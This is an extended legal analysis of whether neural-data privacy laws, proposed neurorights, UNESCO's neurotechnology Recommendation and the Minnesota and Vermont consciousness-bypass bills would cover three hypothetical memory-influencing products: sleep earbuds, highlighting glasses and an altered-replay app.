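The European Union has no separate category for neural data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including an EEG recording tied to a customer's account. Stricter rules apply to a brain recording only if it falls into one of a closed list of special categories, which include health data, genetic data, data about sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

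Neural data is most likely to qualify as health data. A recording that shows disturbed sleep or signs of epilepsy probably qualifies, while one that shows which of two logos held someone's attention probably does not. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly, and held in 2022 that data can count if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. Protection still depends on what the recording reveals, which a company may not know when it starts recording.

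### Does controlling the data control the influence?

Colorado's legislators were worried about more than privacy, finding that neurotechnologies can "monitor, decode, and manipulate brain activity", but the part of their act that binds businesses only adds a category of protected data. Montana's definition of neurotechnology also includes devices that alter how the nervous system responds, but the duties in its law concern data.

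One argument for using neural data laws to limit influence on memory rests on three premises that are true of only some products. The premises are that a company needs information about a person to influence their memory, that the useful information comes from the nervous system, and that a company legally barred from collecting that information cannot exert the influence.

In the glasses case, the company needs no information about the wearer. The software only has to recognise a sponsor's cereal box on a shelf and brighten it, which it can do in the same way for everyone. Researchers have also changed people's memories, often without knowing anything about them. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested AI-edited photographs, everyone in a group saw the same edits, and memory errors still rose. Personal information would probably make such techniques more effective, but they work without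 it. Both versions of the glasses case therefore fall outside the neural data laws.

If the maker added eye tracking, the glasses could learn which highlights worked on a particular wearer. That information would be personal data, and some privacy laws would restrict it, but it would not be neural data under California or Montana law. Connecticut's law does not expressly exclude inferred data, so a lawyer could argue that eye tracking measures the brain indirectly. Victory expects the Connecticut law to cover only tools such as EEG and brain-computer interfaces, which seems the more natural reading.

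Neither version of the replay case falls under the neural data laws, because the data involved is personal but not neural. The app may need only the user's own recordings, and a video of a birthday party does not measure anyone's nervous system. The agreeable chatbot in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues likewise used only what people had just typed.

The GDPR is more useful here because it covers recordings of every kind. It requires businesses to process personal data transparently and to keep it accurate for the purpose they collected it for. If the maker doesn't disclose that the app alters replays, the user believes the app shows events as they happened, so an altered replay arguably breaches both requirements. The accuracy argument is untested, and it largely fails once the maker discloses that the replay differs from the recording.

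The earbud case suits the argument best because the product does read brain signals. In the undisclosed version, the user has agreed to this to sleep better, but the company also uses the signals to time sounds that advertisers have chosen. Vermont's law will restrict this second use. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* explains that a company will need consent and may use neural data only as "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which it was collected. The law firm gives advertising insights as an example of an unrelated use that this would normally rule out. Timing an advertiser's sounds is at least as unrelated to improving sleep, so the undisclosed version counts as covered once the law takes effect in 2028.

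An older rule in California's general privacy law has a similar effect. It requires a business to keep its use of any personal information compatible with the context in which it collected that information. Because the rule covers shopping histories as well as brain waves, classifying the signals as neural data adds little in this case.

The disclosed earbuds are a harder case, though they are arguably covered. The wording of the Vermont law does not settle whether a company could list targeted advertising among its purposes from the start and then argue that advertising is reasonably necessary to those purposes. The law firm Cooley raises this question and advises companies that want to try this approach to consult experienced privacy lawyers.

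But even a clear breach concerns only the company's use of the signal. The maker could stop reading brain waves, estimate sleep from movement instead, and keep playing the advertisers' sounds. The sounds would be less well timed and might wake people up, so the law would probably weaken the influence without prohibiting it. Limits on keeping or selling data also do little about a device that reads a signal, plays a sound and deletes the reading a second later.

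### Wider categories

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (October 2026), Daniel Solove, an American professor of privacy law, argues that states have chosen too narrow a category. He accepts that protecting neural data is necessary but calls it "far from sufficient". He objects partly to definitions that omit the peripheral nervous system, as two of the first five state laws do. His larger objection is that companies can learn a great deal about people's mental lives from data that has nothing to do with nerves, so a law that protects only neural data cannot keep the mind private, even if its definition covers the whole nervous system.

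Solove (2026) gives the evidence in a second essay from the same month, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*. It begins with the retailer Target, which worked out that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Researchers have also used Facebook likes to infer people's political party with 85 percent accuracy and their drug use with 65 percent. The drug-use figure is not very impressive, but these findings come from old methods and a single kind of data, and current AI can combine many kinds.

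Solove concludes that consent means little when a company can infer facts that its privacy notice never mentioned, and that lawmakers cannot sensibly list the sensitive kinds of data if ordinary data reveals the same things. The second conclusion is a serious problem for the state laws, which work by adding items to such a list. Delaware's rule on inferences is meant to address this, but it makes it harder to tell which data counts as sensitive, because a business may not know in advance what its data could reveal.

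Solove's criticism refutes the premise that the useful data is neural, but it only partly addresses influence. A law covering more than neural data could reach glasses that track each wearer's gaze and adjust the highlights to suit. It would still miss glasses that show everyone the same highlight, because Solove is concerned with what companies can learn about a mind, and companies learn nothing about the wearer from these glasses.

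### Rules about use

José M. Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argues in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the law should depend on what people do with brain data. He is mainly concerned with basic research. Definitions that vary by state make it difficult for scientists to collect and share recordings. He argues that rules about use could protect both the researchers and the people whose data they study.

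His main example is the Chilean case against Emotiv, in which he contributed to a brief supporting the plaintiff, Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator. Girardi had bought an EEG headset and chosen the free licence. He could not access his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence, while the company kept them in its cloud and could share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. The example fits the argument well because Girardi had bought the headset to have his brain activity measured, and his objection was to what happened to the recordings afterwards.

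Some American bills already combine the two approaches, and a survey by Cooley (2026) describes several from early 2026. As introduced, Alabama's HB 263 would restrict marketing to people on the basis of their neural data, and Illinois's SB 2994 would stop employers from relying on such data in hiring. An advertiser who used a sleeping customer's brain signals to choose which sounds to play might well fall under the Alabama bill. But both bills start from a definition of neural data, so they have the same gaps as the laws already in force.

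A second Illinois bill, HB 5179, comes close to covering the glasses. It defines a "neural device" to include an optical or acoustical system capable of modifying how the central nervous system responds to its surroundings. Read literally, that includes glasses that draw the eye to a cereal box, as well as many televisions. But the duties apply only to someone who uses the device to monitor, record, analyse or manipulate a person's neural data. The glasses may change brain activity, but they do not handle information about it, so the duties do not apply.

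Any rule about the use of data, however well drafted, has the same limit. It can forbid a company from using heart rate, gaze or brain waves to decide what a customer should remember. To cover a company that influences memory without using data about the customer, the rule would have to prohibit the influence itself.

In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a paper on governing brain data that also favours attention to context. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper includes a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally sort their data into four kinds: physiological, non-physiological, inferred (such as an AI model's conclusions about emotions) and ancillary (such as technical information from a device). The OECD's Christina Michelakaki thinks a single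 set of rules is unlikely to work because the companies collect, process and earn money from the data in such different ways.

The paper recommends clearer classification of brain data, clearer responsibilities for those who handle it, common standards and more international cooperation. Jared Genser, a human-rights lawyer and outside general counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the sixteen companies reported dealing with medical-device regulators, while almost none reported any contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies are too few to describe an industry, but if the pattern holds more widely, the agencies responsible for enforcing rules on brain data have had almost no contact with the companies that collect it. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance in early 2027.

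### The case for keeping the category

The best reason to treat brain data separately is that users of neurotechnology cannot choose which neural information they disclose, as Colorado's legislators found, whereas someone who likes a page on Facebook at least decides to click. The legislators also found that users are unlikely to understand how far others can decode this information, and may disclose things they do not know about themselves. Companies can also keep recordings and analyse them again with better software, so a person who consents today cannot know what companies will be able to learn from a recording in ten years.

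How much brain recordings can reveal is disputed. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices that measure signals at the scalp can infer attention, emotion, sexual orientation and even inner language. That is far more than the broad patterns, such as deep sleep, that NextSense says its earbuds detect. The California committee describes an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin in which participants first listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. A model trained on the scans then produced text that often described the events in silent films they were watching. The experiment required a hospital scanner and 16 hours of cooperation, so it doesn't show what earbuds can do, but it makes it hard to maintain that brain recordings will never reveal more than sleep and drowsiness.

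*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* defends "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that legislatures should write specific rules for neural information as they have for genetic information. Such rules are easier to apply than broader ones because a company knows whether its product contains an EEG sensor, and a regulator can check by inspecting it. A law covering everything that might reveal a mental state would apply to nearly every website, and a regulator with a small staff would have to decide where to begin. Genser recommends beginning with neural data and the inferences that companies draw from it.

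The category of neural data also matters for influence in one way that Solove's criticism does not address. The nap experiment by Ai and colleagues suggests that brain signals may show which sounds are working while the customer is still asleep. Without those signals, an earbud maker would have to wait for the customer to buy something to find out. A limit on neural data can keep the company from using brain signals to improve the sounds, though not from playing them.

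Vermont's law may also make such practices easier to discover. From 2028, a company must write an assessment weighing the benefits and the risks to consumers before it processes neural data, and the attorney general can demand to see it during an investigation. An earbud maker that let advertisers choose the sounds would have to assess its use of the brain signals, but the maker of the glasses would not need to write an assessment unless it also handled another kind of sensitive data.

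## Mental integrity, cognitive liberty and the other proposed neurorights

A right against having one's mind altered would apply no matter what data a company collected, so it could cover products that change memory without measuring the brain. But most of the proposed neurorights are narrower than their names suggest, because their definitions were written for implants, brain stimulation and brain scanners. Few of these rights are law anywhere, so the classifications below treat each proposal as if a legislature had adopted it word for word.

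### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

Cognitive liberty is the oldest of the proposals. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces it to two American writers of the early 2000s, Boire and Sententia. Sententia defined it as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". The word "neuroright" dates from April 2017, when the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno used it for a set of four rights. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) defines each of them.

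Ienca and Andorno take their concept of cognitive liberty from the German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, who described a right to change one's mental states with neurotechnology and a right to refuse it. They adopt only the right to refuse, which they mostly describe as protection against coercion. They concede that this leaves a lot out, since someone can intrude on a person's mind without coercion if that person never notices. Buyers of the undisclosed earbuds are in that position, because nobody forced them to wear the earbuds and they don't know what they might refuse.

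Mental privacy protects any information a neurotechnology device records about a person's brain, including signals the person cannot consciously control. It restricts how the information is used as well as whether it is collected. An earbud maker would violate it by using sleep recordings to choose when to play advertisers' sounds, without telling anyone.

A threat to mental integrity is the hardest of the four to prove, because the action must involve direct access to and manipulation of neural signals, happen without the person's informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. The main examples are attacks on medical and military devices, such as a criminal overriding the brain signals that steer someone's wheelchair. Ienca and Andorno also discuss "memory engineering", citing an experiment in which researchers used laser light to erase selected memories and then restore them.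 Nobody had tried this on humans at the time.

The requirement of harm makes this right much narrower than the usual description of it as protection against others altering a person's mind without authorisation. Later writers have tended to drop the harm requirement. *Neurorights*, a July 2026 article on law reform in Brazil, describes mental integrity as protection against interventions that could harm, alter or improperly exploit neural functioning, so an alteration could violate the right without causing harm. Two people can therefore both support "mental integrity" and disagree about whether a harmless change to a memory violates it.

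The right to psychological continuity is meant to fill part of this gap. It protects a person's identity, and the coherence of their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, from changes that others make without consent, even if those changes cause no harm. Ienca and Andorno developed it partly from studies of patients with deep brain stimulation, some of whom no longer felt like themselves after surgery. They also apply it to removing, altering, adding or replacing memories that matter to a person's sense of who they are, and to marketing that changes people's preferences without their noticing.

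### The Neurorights Foundation and Farahany

About half a year after Ienca and Andorno's article, 25 researchers coordinated by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering published a paper in *Nature* calling for neurorights in international treaties. Yuste later founded an organisation to campaign for them, now called the Neurorights Foundation. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) gives the Foundation's list: mental identity, mental agency (also called free will), mental privacy, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The last two have little to do with influence on memory.

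The fullest public wording of these rights in 2022 was a few sentences on the campaign's website, which *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) reproduces. Under the right to free will, people should control their own decisions "without unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". Under the right to personal identity, boundaries must "prohibit technology from disrupting the sense of self". Only the first phrase is limited to neurotechnology. That may be an accident of drafting, but it affects the replay case.

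In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Duke University law professor Nita Farahany defines cognitive liberty more broadly, as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She bases it on existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, and wants human-rights bodies to update their interpretation of those rights. Her definition does not depend on the kind of device or on whether the influence is an electric current or a picture.

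### Applying the rights to the three cases

The table classifies the undisclosed version of each case.

| Proposed right | Earbuds | Glasses | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty (Ienca and Andorno) | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mental privacy (Ienca and Andorno) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mental integrity (Ienca and Andorno) | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
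| Psychological continuity (Ienca and Andorno) | Covered | Arguably covered | Arguably covered |
| Free will (Neurorights Foundation) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Personal identity (Neurorights Foundation) | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| Cognitive liberty (Farahany) | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Arguably covered |

Most of these rights cover the earbuds, because they contain neural sensors and act on people without their knowledge. The right to mental integrity is less certain to apply. The sensors have direct access to neural signals, but the sounds reach the brain through the ear, so a company could deny that it manipulates those signals directly. It could also argue that remembering a brand of crisps slightly better does no harm. A customer whose sleep suffered would have a stronger claim than one whose memory changed.

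The glasses influence people through their senses, and psychological continuity is the only one of Ienca and Andorno's four rights with a real chance of covering that. Their own example of what it covers is advertising with subliminal stimuli, which are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice consciously, that make someone prefer one item to another. Such stimuli work through ordinary sight and hearing. In their conclusion, however, Ienca and Andorno limit the right to changes that others bring about "through the use of invasive or non-invasive neurotechnology". An image hidden in an advertisement is not neurotechnology, even if the agency used a brain scanner to design it, so they would have to drop either the example or the limit.

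The wearer of the glasses can see the highlight but doesn't know its purpose or its effect on memory. A supermarket does much the same thing when it puts its most profitable cereal at eye level. Without the limit, if psychological continuity covers every unrequested change in what people prefer, it covers supermarkets too. Consent is the only test in the definition that could distinguish the two cases, and shops don't ask for it either.

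In the replay case, the answer depends on which memory changes. Ienca and Andorno are concerned with memories relevant to how people recognise themselves. In the experiment by Cuperus and colleagues, altered replays of sports performances changed how competent people felt, and a memory of one's own ability is plausibly part of one's identity. By contrast, a replay that adds a guest to a birthday party gives the user a false belief about the past but leaves them recognisably the same person, with the same preferences. A court applying this right would have to decide how important a memory must be, and neither Ienca and Andorno nor the Foundation offers much guidance on that.

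The definition also refers to protecting "the underlying neural functioning", but this does not narrow the right, because every new memory involves a change in the brain, including one formed in a conversation.

Disclosure removes most of this protection. Ienca and Andorno's rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity apply only when the person has not consented, and the Foundation's right to free will covers only "unknown" manipulation. If going ahead after reading a plain explanation counts as consent, all three disclosed cases probably fall outside these rights. Farahany's cognitive liberty may even protect the user's choice to go ahead, since self-determination includes decisions to alter one's own mind.

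### The argument that the threat is new

The case for adopting new rights has three premises: neurotechnology poses a new kind of threat, existing rights do not cover it, and naming a right would help. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Ienca and Andorno acknowledge that interrogation and lie detectors threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners, and that drugs and hypnosis threatened mental integrity, but they think neurotechnology allows a new degree of access. Older methods worked through speech, behaviour or pulse, and were unreliable and unselective, whereas neurotechnology can target particular neural processes.

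Bublitz replies that a difference of degree does not justify a separate class of rights. He rejects neuroexceptionalism and asks what makes neural data so special compared with a person's search history, movements or bank records. *Neurorights in the Constitution*, a 2024 paper, similarly describes the warnings about a Pandora's box as an updated version of the fear of technology. In 2022, Bublitz also expected that these technologies would not cause widespread human-rights concerns for another decade. Genser and colleagues, who campaign for neurorights, gave a similar timeline that year, writing that most devices able to alter brain activity might be more than ten years away.

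Of the three memory cases, the evidence supports the claim of novelty only for sounds played during sleep. These sounds affect memory selectively, as the home study by Salfi and colleagues found, and a sleeping person cannot question them. This kind of influence has few precedents. Altered replays are less novel, because psychologists were planting false memories with questions and interviews long before headsets existed. The replays may be cheaper and easier to distribute, which could matter a great deal in practice, but they do not give anyone a new kind of access to the mind.

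### Whether existing rights already apply

Genser and colleagues reviewed seven UN human-rights treaties and concluded that they are "ill-equipped" to protect neurorights. Their most convincing example is the UN convention against torture, which defines torture as requiring severe pain or suffering. That definition might not apply if police used a headset to extract a confession without causing pain, injury or trauma. They also found that identity was the worst protected of the Foundation's five rights, partly because the treaties and the official comments on them do not define terms such as "conscience".

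The campaign's website argued more simply that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no provisions for neurotechnology because nobody could have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz accepts that nobody could have imagined it, but denies that the Declaration therefore has no provisions for it. Legislators write human rights in general terms so that they will apply to cases nobody foresaw, and courts and UN bodies keep reinterpreting them. He sees mental privacy as part of privacy. Warren and Brandeis, the American lawyers whose 1890 article founded the modern right to privacy, already described a person's right to decide how far to share "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

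Among existing rights, freedom of thought is the strongest candidate for dealing with influence. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, guarantees it to everyone. Most rights can be limited for sufficiently important public interests, but Ienca notes that the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, allows no limits on freedom of thought. In *The Freedom of Thought* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered. Under this proposal, the route the influence takes would not rule out any of the three cases.

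The scope of the right then depends on the word "impermissibly". Because freedom of thought is absolute, a government cannot defend an interference by pointing to its benefits. If a brighter cereal box counted as an interference, no state could justify allowing it, or most other advertising. Courts would presumably avoid this result by reading the right narrowly and setting a high threshold for interference. Secretly reinforcing memories in people who are asleep might meet that threshold, but highlighting groceries almost certainly would not.

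Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone "the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". Ienca and Andorno think this is not enough, because the rest of the article deals with medicine and biology (informed consent, trade in body parts, eugenics and cloning), and because they understand "mental integrity" here as mental health. They want the right reinterpreted to cover neurotechnology. But the opening sentence is not limited to medicine or mental health, and the medical rules follow it as particular applications. A court could therefore interpret the right to cover changes to a person's memory without any amendment to the Charter.

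A more serious obstacle is that the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so a customer could not normally sue an earbud maker for breaching Article 3. The article matters mainly as a guide to interpreting the laws that do bind companies. The treaties similarly oblige states to protect people, including from businesses, and leave the means to national law.

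Other human-rights bodies have mostly started from existing rights. Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights* reviews six areas at risk, including freedom of thought, privacy, and mental and bodily integrity, all of which are established in human-rights law. *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights* (Ligthart and Istace, December 2025) addresses how governments should apply human rights to the use of neurotechnology.

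The two sides are closer than they sound. Genser and colleagues found that agency, the right most relevant to manipulation, was the best protected of their five, with at least some protection in four treaties. Their main legal recommendation is for UN committees to interpret existing treaties more fully. They would also add non-binding standards, and would consider a new treaty only if gaps remained. Bublitz also wants existing rights developed further, and objects to declaring new ones first. He seems to be right, at least for influence on memory. The difficulty there is that nobody has settled how much influence is too much, and naming a new right would not resolve that.

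### Whether naming a right helps

Both sides apply the test for new human rights that the international lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984. A new right should reflect a fundamentally important value, be consistent with existing law without merely repeating it, be able to attract wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties. Ienca and Andorno think their four proposed rights pass this test, while Bublitz concludes that none of the campaign's five does.

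He objects to a right to free will because philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has "ultimate control" over their decisions, and he thinks legislators should not write that dispute into law. He is more open to a right against manipulation, and accepts that current protection may have gaps. But such a right would need a theory of what manipulation is, which another declaration that manipulation is wrong would not supply. Bills in Minnesota and Vermont try to define manipulation of brain activity.

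He also warns that a badly drafted human right is hard to correct, because human rights restrict what democratic majorities can decide. He adds that strict limits on neural data could obstruct medical research, that strong mental privacy could keep useful evidence out of court, and that existing human rights may lose some of their force if every important interest becomes one. He concludes that the lobbying should stop. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports Yuste's reply that some of the criticism is "poorly informed".

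Ienca and Andorno answer the general worry by pointing to UNESCO, which adopted declarations on the human genome and on genetic data as genetics advanced. They see neurorights as the next step of the same kind. Naming a right separately can also draw attention to a problem that courts would otherwise be slow to notice. Even Bublitz accepts that separating a specific right from a general one is sometimes useful for doctrinal or symbolic reasons, though he wants compelling arguments for doing so.

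### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

Chile is the best place to look for evidence on whether naming a right helps. In 2021 it amended Article 19 of its constitution, with advice from Yuste and his colleagues. Under the new text, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect life and physical and mental integrity. Legislators must regulate how people use such technology on others, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

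This wording is broader than most of the academic proposals. It applies to technology in general and does not mention neurotechnology. It protects brain activity as well as brain data, and it does not require harm. It arguably covers all three undisclosed cases. Chileans can also bring a constitutional complaint directly against a private company, so a customer would not have to wait for the government to act.

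However, Article 19 already protected physical and psychological integrity before the amendment. In a 2021 analysis, the Chilean lawyer Danielle Zaror Miralles and two colleagues questioned whether brain activity needed further constitutional protection.

The first major case came two years later, when Guido Girardi's complaint about his Emotiv recordings reached the Supreme Court. In August 2023 the court ruled unanimously in his favour and ordered Emotiv to erase the recordings. It found violations of the Article 19 guarantees of physical and psychological integrity and of private life. The court thus treated the unauthorised use of brain data as a violation of mental integrity, although nobody had altered Girardi's mind.

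Supporters present the ruling as the first enforcement of a neuroright, but it can also be read as an ordinary data-protection decision involving an unusual headset. Both guarantees were older than the amendment, and a court could have ordered research data deleted on the ground of private life alone. The amendment probably made the judges take the brain more seriously, but a single case can't show that they would have ruled differently without it.

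The ruling gives even less guidance on technologies that influence memory or cognition. Deleting a recording is a simple remedy when a company has misused it, but deleting a headset app's files will not restore someone's original memory of their father's funeral if the app has changed it. No court has yet had to decide what would count as a remedy for such a change.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. According to a brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions, it covers neurotechnologies, meaning devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, for instance by measuring or influencing brain activity.

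The treatment of data suggests that "interact with" has a narrower meaning than its literal one, which would include a bedside lamp. The Recommendation covers eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer mental states, but the brochure describes these as data collected without neurotechnology. Glasses are therefore not neurotechnology merely because they track the wearer's gaze, although the rules on data would apply if someone used the gaze data to infer mental states.

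The provisions on consumer products cover two of the devices in the test cases, extended reality glasses and smart earbuds with neural sensors, which should have accessible and straightforward ways to opt out. States should also make sure that neurotechnology does not lead to manipulation, especially where a device exploits the brain's dopamine reward system. Another paragraph covers recommender systems, priming and nudging, neuromarketing, marketing during sleep and dreams, and closed-loop environments, which adjust a user's experience in response to their signals.

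The brochure says only that states should "address" the questions these practices raise. *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, published on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, describes the same part of the Recommendation in firmer terms. It says the Recommendation asks states to prohibit neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict its use for nudging, and set specific rules for neuromarketing. States are also asked to apply existing consumer-protection principles to neurotechnology.

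A ban on marketing during sleep fits the earbud case almost exactly. The earbuds are neurotechnology, the customer is asleep, and advertisers choose some of the sounds. A law containing the ban would cover the undisclosed version, and it would also cover the disclosed version if it had no exception for consent. None of the rights in the table clearly covers the disclosed version, because almost all of them no longer apply once the user agrees. A specific prohibition also avoids the argument about free will and identity, since a regulator only has to establish that the customer was asleep and that the sound was marketing.

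The other two cases are much harder to bring under the Recommendation. Its provision on glasses applies to those with neural sensors, and its limits on nudging apply to neural data. Glasses that show every wearer the same highlight use neither, so they are not covered. The replay app is an immersive product, but it does not need to respond to the user's brain or body. If it tracked heart rate to find out which alterations moved people most, the rules on inferring mental states would arguably apply to that use. Without such tracking, the altered replay is outside the Recommendation.

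UNESCO's text is non-binding guidance for governments writing their own laws. According to the UNESCO announcement (Smedley, 2025), it "entered into force" on 12 November 2025, but nobody can sue a company for breaching it, and no regulator can impose a fine under it. Member states are expected to bring UNESCO recommendations before their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they remain free to do very little. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

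Non-binding texts can still have legal effects. Inside Privacy points out that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, and that regulators could cite the new recommendation as persuasive authority when enforcing laws such as the GDPR. A court deciding whether sleep advertising is fair might well consider that governments around the world had agreed to discourage it, but it would find little to cite in a case about glasses or replays.

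### The Secretary-General's report on justice systems

The UN's most recent contribution is *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres on courts, police and prisons, dated 27 August 2026. Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human-rights official, presented it to the General Assembly on 15 October. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), the report makes ten recommendations, none of them binding.

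Guterres asks states to prohibit any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system. The ban would cover neuromodulation (changing the activity of the nervous system) and devices said to read thoughts, intentions or memories. Police in India already use such a device. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that they experienced the events. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing people to take a related test violates the protection against self-incrimination. Suspects may still agree to be tested, and some ask for it to clear their names.

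Guterres's position is stricter than the one Ienca and Andorno took in 2017. They treated mental privacy as a right with exceptions, and saw an initial case for letting courts compel a brain scan by warrant when there were reasonable grounds to suspect someone of a serious crime. They were unsure whether a recorded memory is more like a blood sample, which courts can often demand, or testimony, which they can't. Guterres would rule out compulsion in either case. Consent would have to be free, informed and revocable, given with access to an independent lawyer, and proved to the highest standard.

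The report's recommendations would affect consumer devices mainly through the data they collect. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report warns that governments could obtain brain recordings from gaming and wellness headsets or use them as evidence. Guterres therefore asks for the highest level of legal protection for neural data, limits on its sale and reuse, and human-rights checks by neurotechnology companies. These recommendations would cover the earbud maker's overnight recordings, whether or not advertisers were involved.

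Rules about neurotechnology would not cover the sounds those earbuds play unless someone used them coercively in a justice setting. They would not cover the replay app either, even if a witness who had watched an altered replay of a crime sincerely testified to things that never happened. No one would have scanned or stimulated the witness's brain, so the rules would give the court no reason to examine the headset.

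## Proposals to ban bypassing a person's conscious decisions

Legislators in Minnesota and Vermont proposed bills that would have banned companies from using brain devices to bypass a person's conscious decisions, with a fine for each violation. These seem to be the only attempts so far to turn a neuroright against manipulation into a consumer-protection rule. Neither ban has become law, though Vermont passed its bill after removing the ban.

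### Minnesota's three bills

Minnesota's first bill was introduced on March 26, 2020 and died on May 17, according to BillTrack50's *HF4522* (2020). Like the later versions, it would have banned companies from using a brain-computer interface to bypass someone's conscious decision making, with an exception for medical procedures and a penalty of up to $10,000 per incident. A second attempt, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1110* (2023), also failed. The third, the Minnesota Legislature's *S.F. No. 1240* (2025), repeats the 2023 text almost word for word.

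S.F. 1240 was introduced on February 10, 2025 and referred to the Senate's judiciary and public safety committee, and its official status lists no vote. It has almost certainly died in committee, because the legislature's regular sessions for 2025 and 2026 are over and bills do not carry over to the next two-year term. Supporters would have to introduce it a fourth time in 2027.

The bill uses the names of Ienca and Andorno's four rights, including mental integrity and psychological continuity. But the fine applies only to breaches of two specific rules, so a company that violated someone's mental integrity in some other way would not be fined. One of the rules requires the company to list its uses of the data and the third parties who will receive it each time a person connects to the device, and the person must approve each one on a separate form. If the device is a pair of earbuds worn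 every night, the person would have to complete these forms every night.

The bill's other rule bans bypassing conscious decision making. A patient could consent in advance to a medical procedure designed to do this, but the bill has no such exception for consumer products, so customers could not consent to a bypass. Only the state attorney general could sue for the penalty.

### Vermont's bill as introduced

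Representative Brian Cina, a social worker from Burlington, and 13 colleagues sponsored H.814, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It rests on four definitions, and the first three match Minnesota's almost exactly:

- A brain-computer interface is a device that lets its user interact with a computer "by means of brain activity only".
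- Neurotechnology means methods and instruments that allow "a direct connection of technical components with the nervous system".
- Consciousness bypass means using neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity "by applying electrical or optical stimuli" without the person's conscious awareness.
- Conscious decision making means making a deliberate decision with awareness and intention.

Under the bill, a manufacturer must not allow anyone to use its brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decision making without that person's specific, written informed consent. Consent is specific if the person gives it in writing for every category of action the device performs. The manufacturer must keep a record of the consent, and withdrawing it must be at least as easy as giving it.

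Under Vermont's bill, consent obtained by using a consciousness bypass would not count. Minnesota's bill has the same rule, which would prevent anyone from using such a device to obtain consent to its own use. The rule would not cover a device that used sound to make its user more agreeable, because that does not fit the definition of a bypass. A Vermont court could probably still reject that consent, since the state's bill also requires consent to be voluntary and fully informed.

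Minnesota's proposed ban covers any company that uses an interface to bypass a person's conscious decisions, which could include an advertiser or an app developer. Vermont's covers only the manufacturer, but holds it responsible for what it lets others do with the device. Vermont's bill also lets people consent to a bypass by an ordinary consumer product.

A breach of the Vermont bill would automatically have been an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The attorney general could have investigated and sued, and consumers would have had the same remedies as under the rest of that act. Treating a breach this way is the most useful idea in the bill. The attorney general must normally show that a practice misled consumers or treated them unfairly, but under the bill it would have been enough to prove that a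 person's conscious decisions were bypassed without valid consent, whether or not anyone bought anything.

### Applying the bans to the three cases

Both bills define "consciousness bypass" but do not use the term in the ban itself, which refers to bypassing conscious decision making. The defined term appears in the heading above the ban and in the rule on invalid consent. A court could therefore read the ban narrowly, as covering only the electrical or optical stimuli in the definition, because the heading uses the defined term. It could also read the ban broadly, as covering any method, including sound, because the legislators chose different words for the ban. The narrow reading has the advantage of giving the definition a larger role in the bill, but the Vermont bill's statement of purpose favours the broad reading because it mentions no kind of stimulus.

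On either reading, the device must be a brain-computer interface.

| Case | Operated by brain activity only? | Electrical or optical stimulus? | Result under both bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds | Arguably | No, sound | Arguably covered |
| Glasses | No | Yes, light from the display | Not covered |
| Replay | No | Yes, light from the headset, along with any sound | Not covered |

The earbuds may meet the first requirement because the sleeper's brain waves alone trigger the sounds. The maker would reply that interacting with a computer means operating it on purpose, as paralysed patients do when they move a cursor with an implant, and that a sleeping person can't do this. Both readings of the definition are reasonable, but its drafters were probably thinking of uses like moving a cursor.

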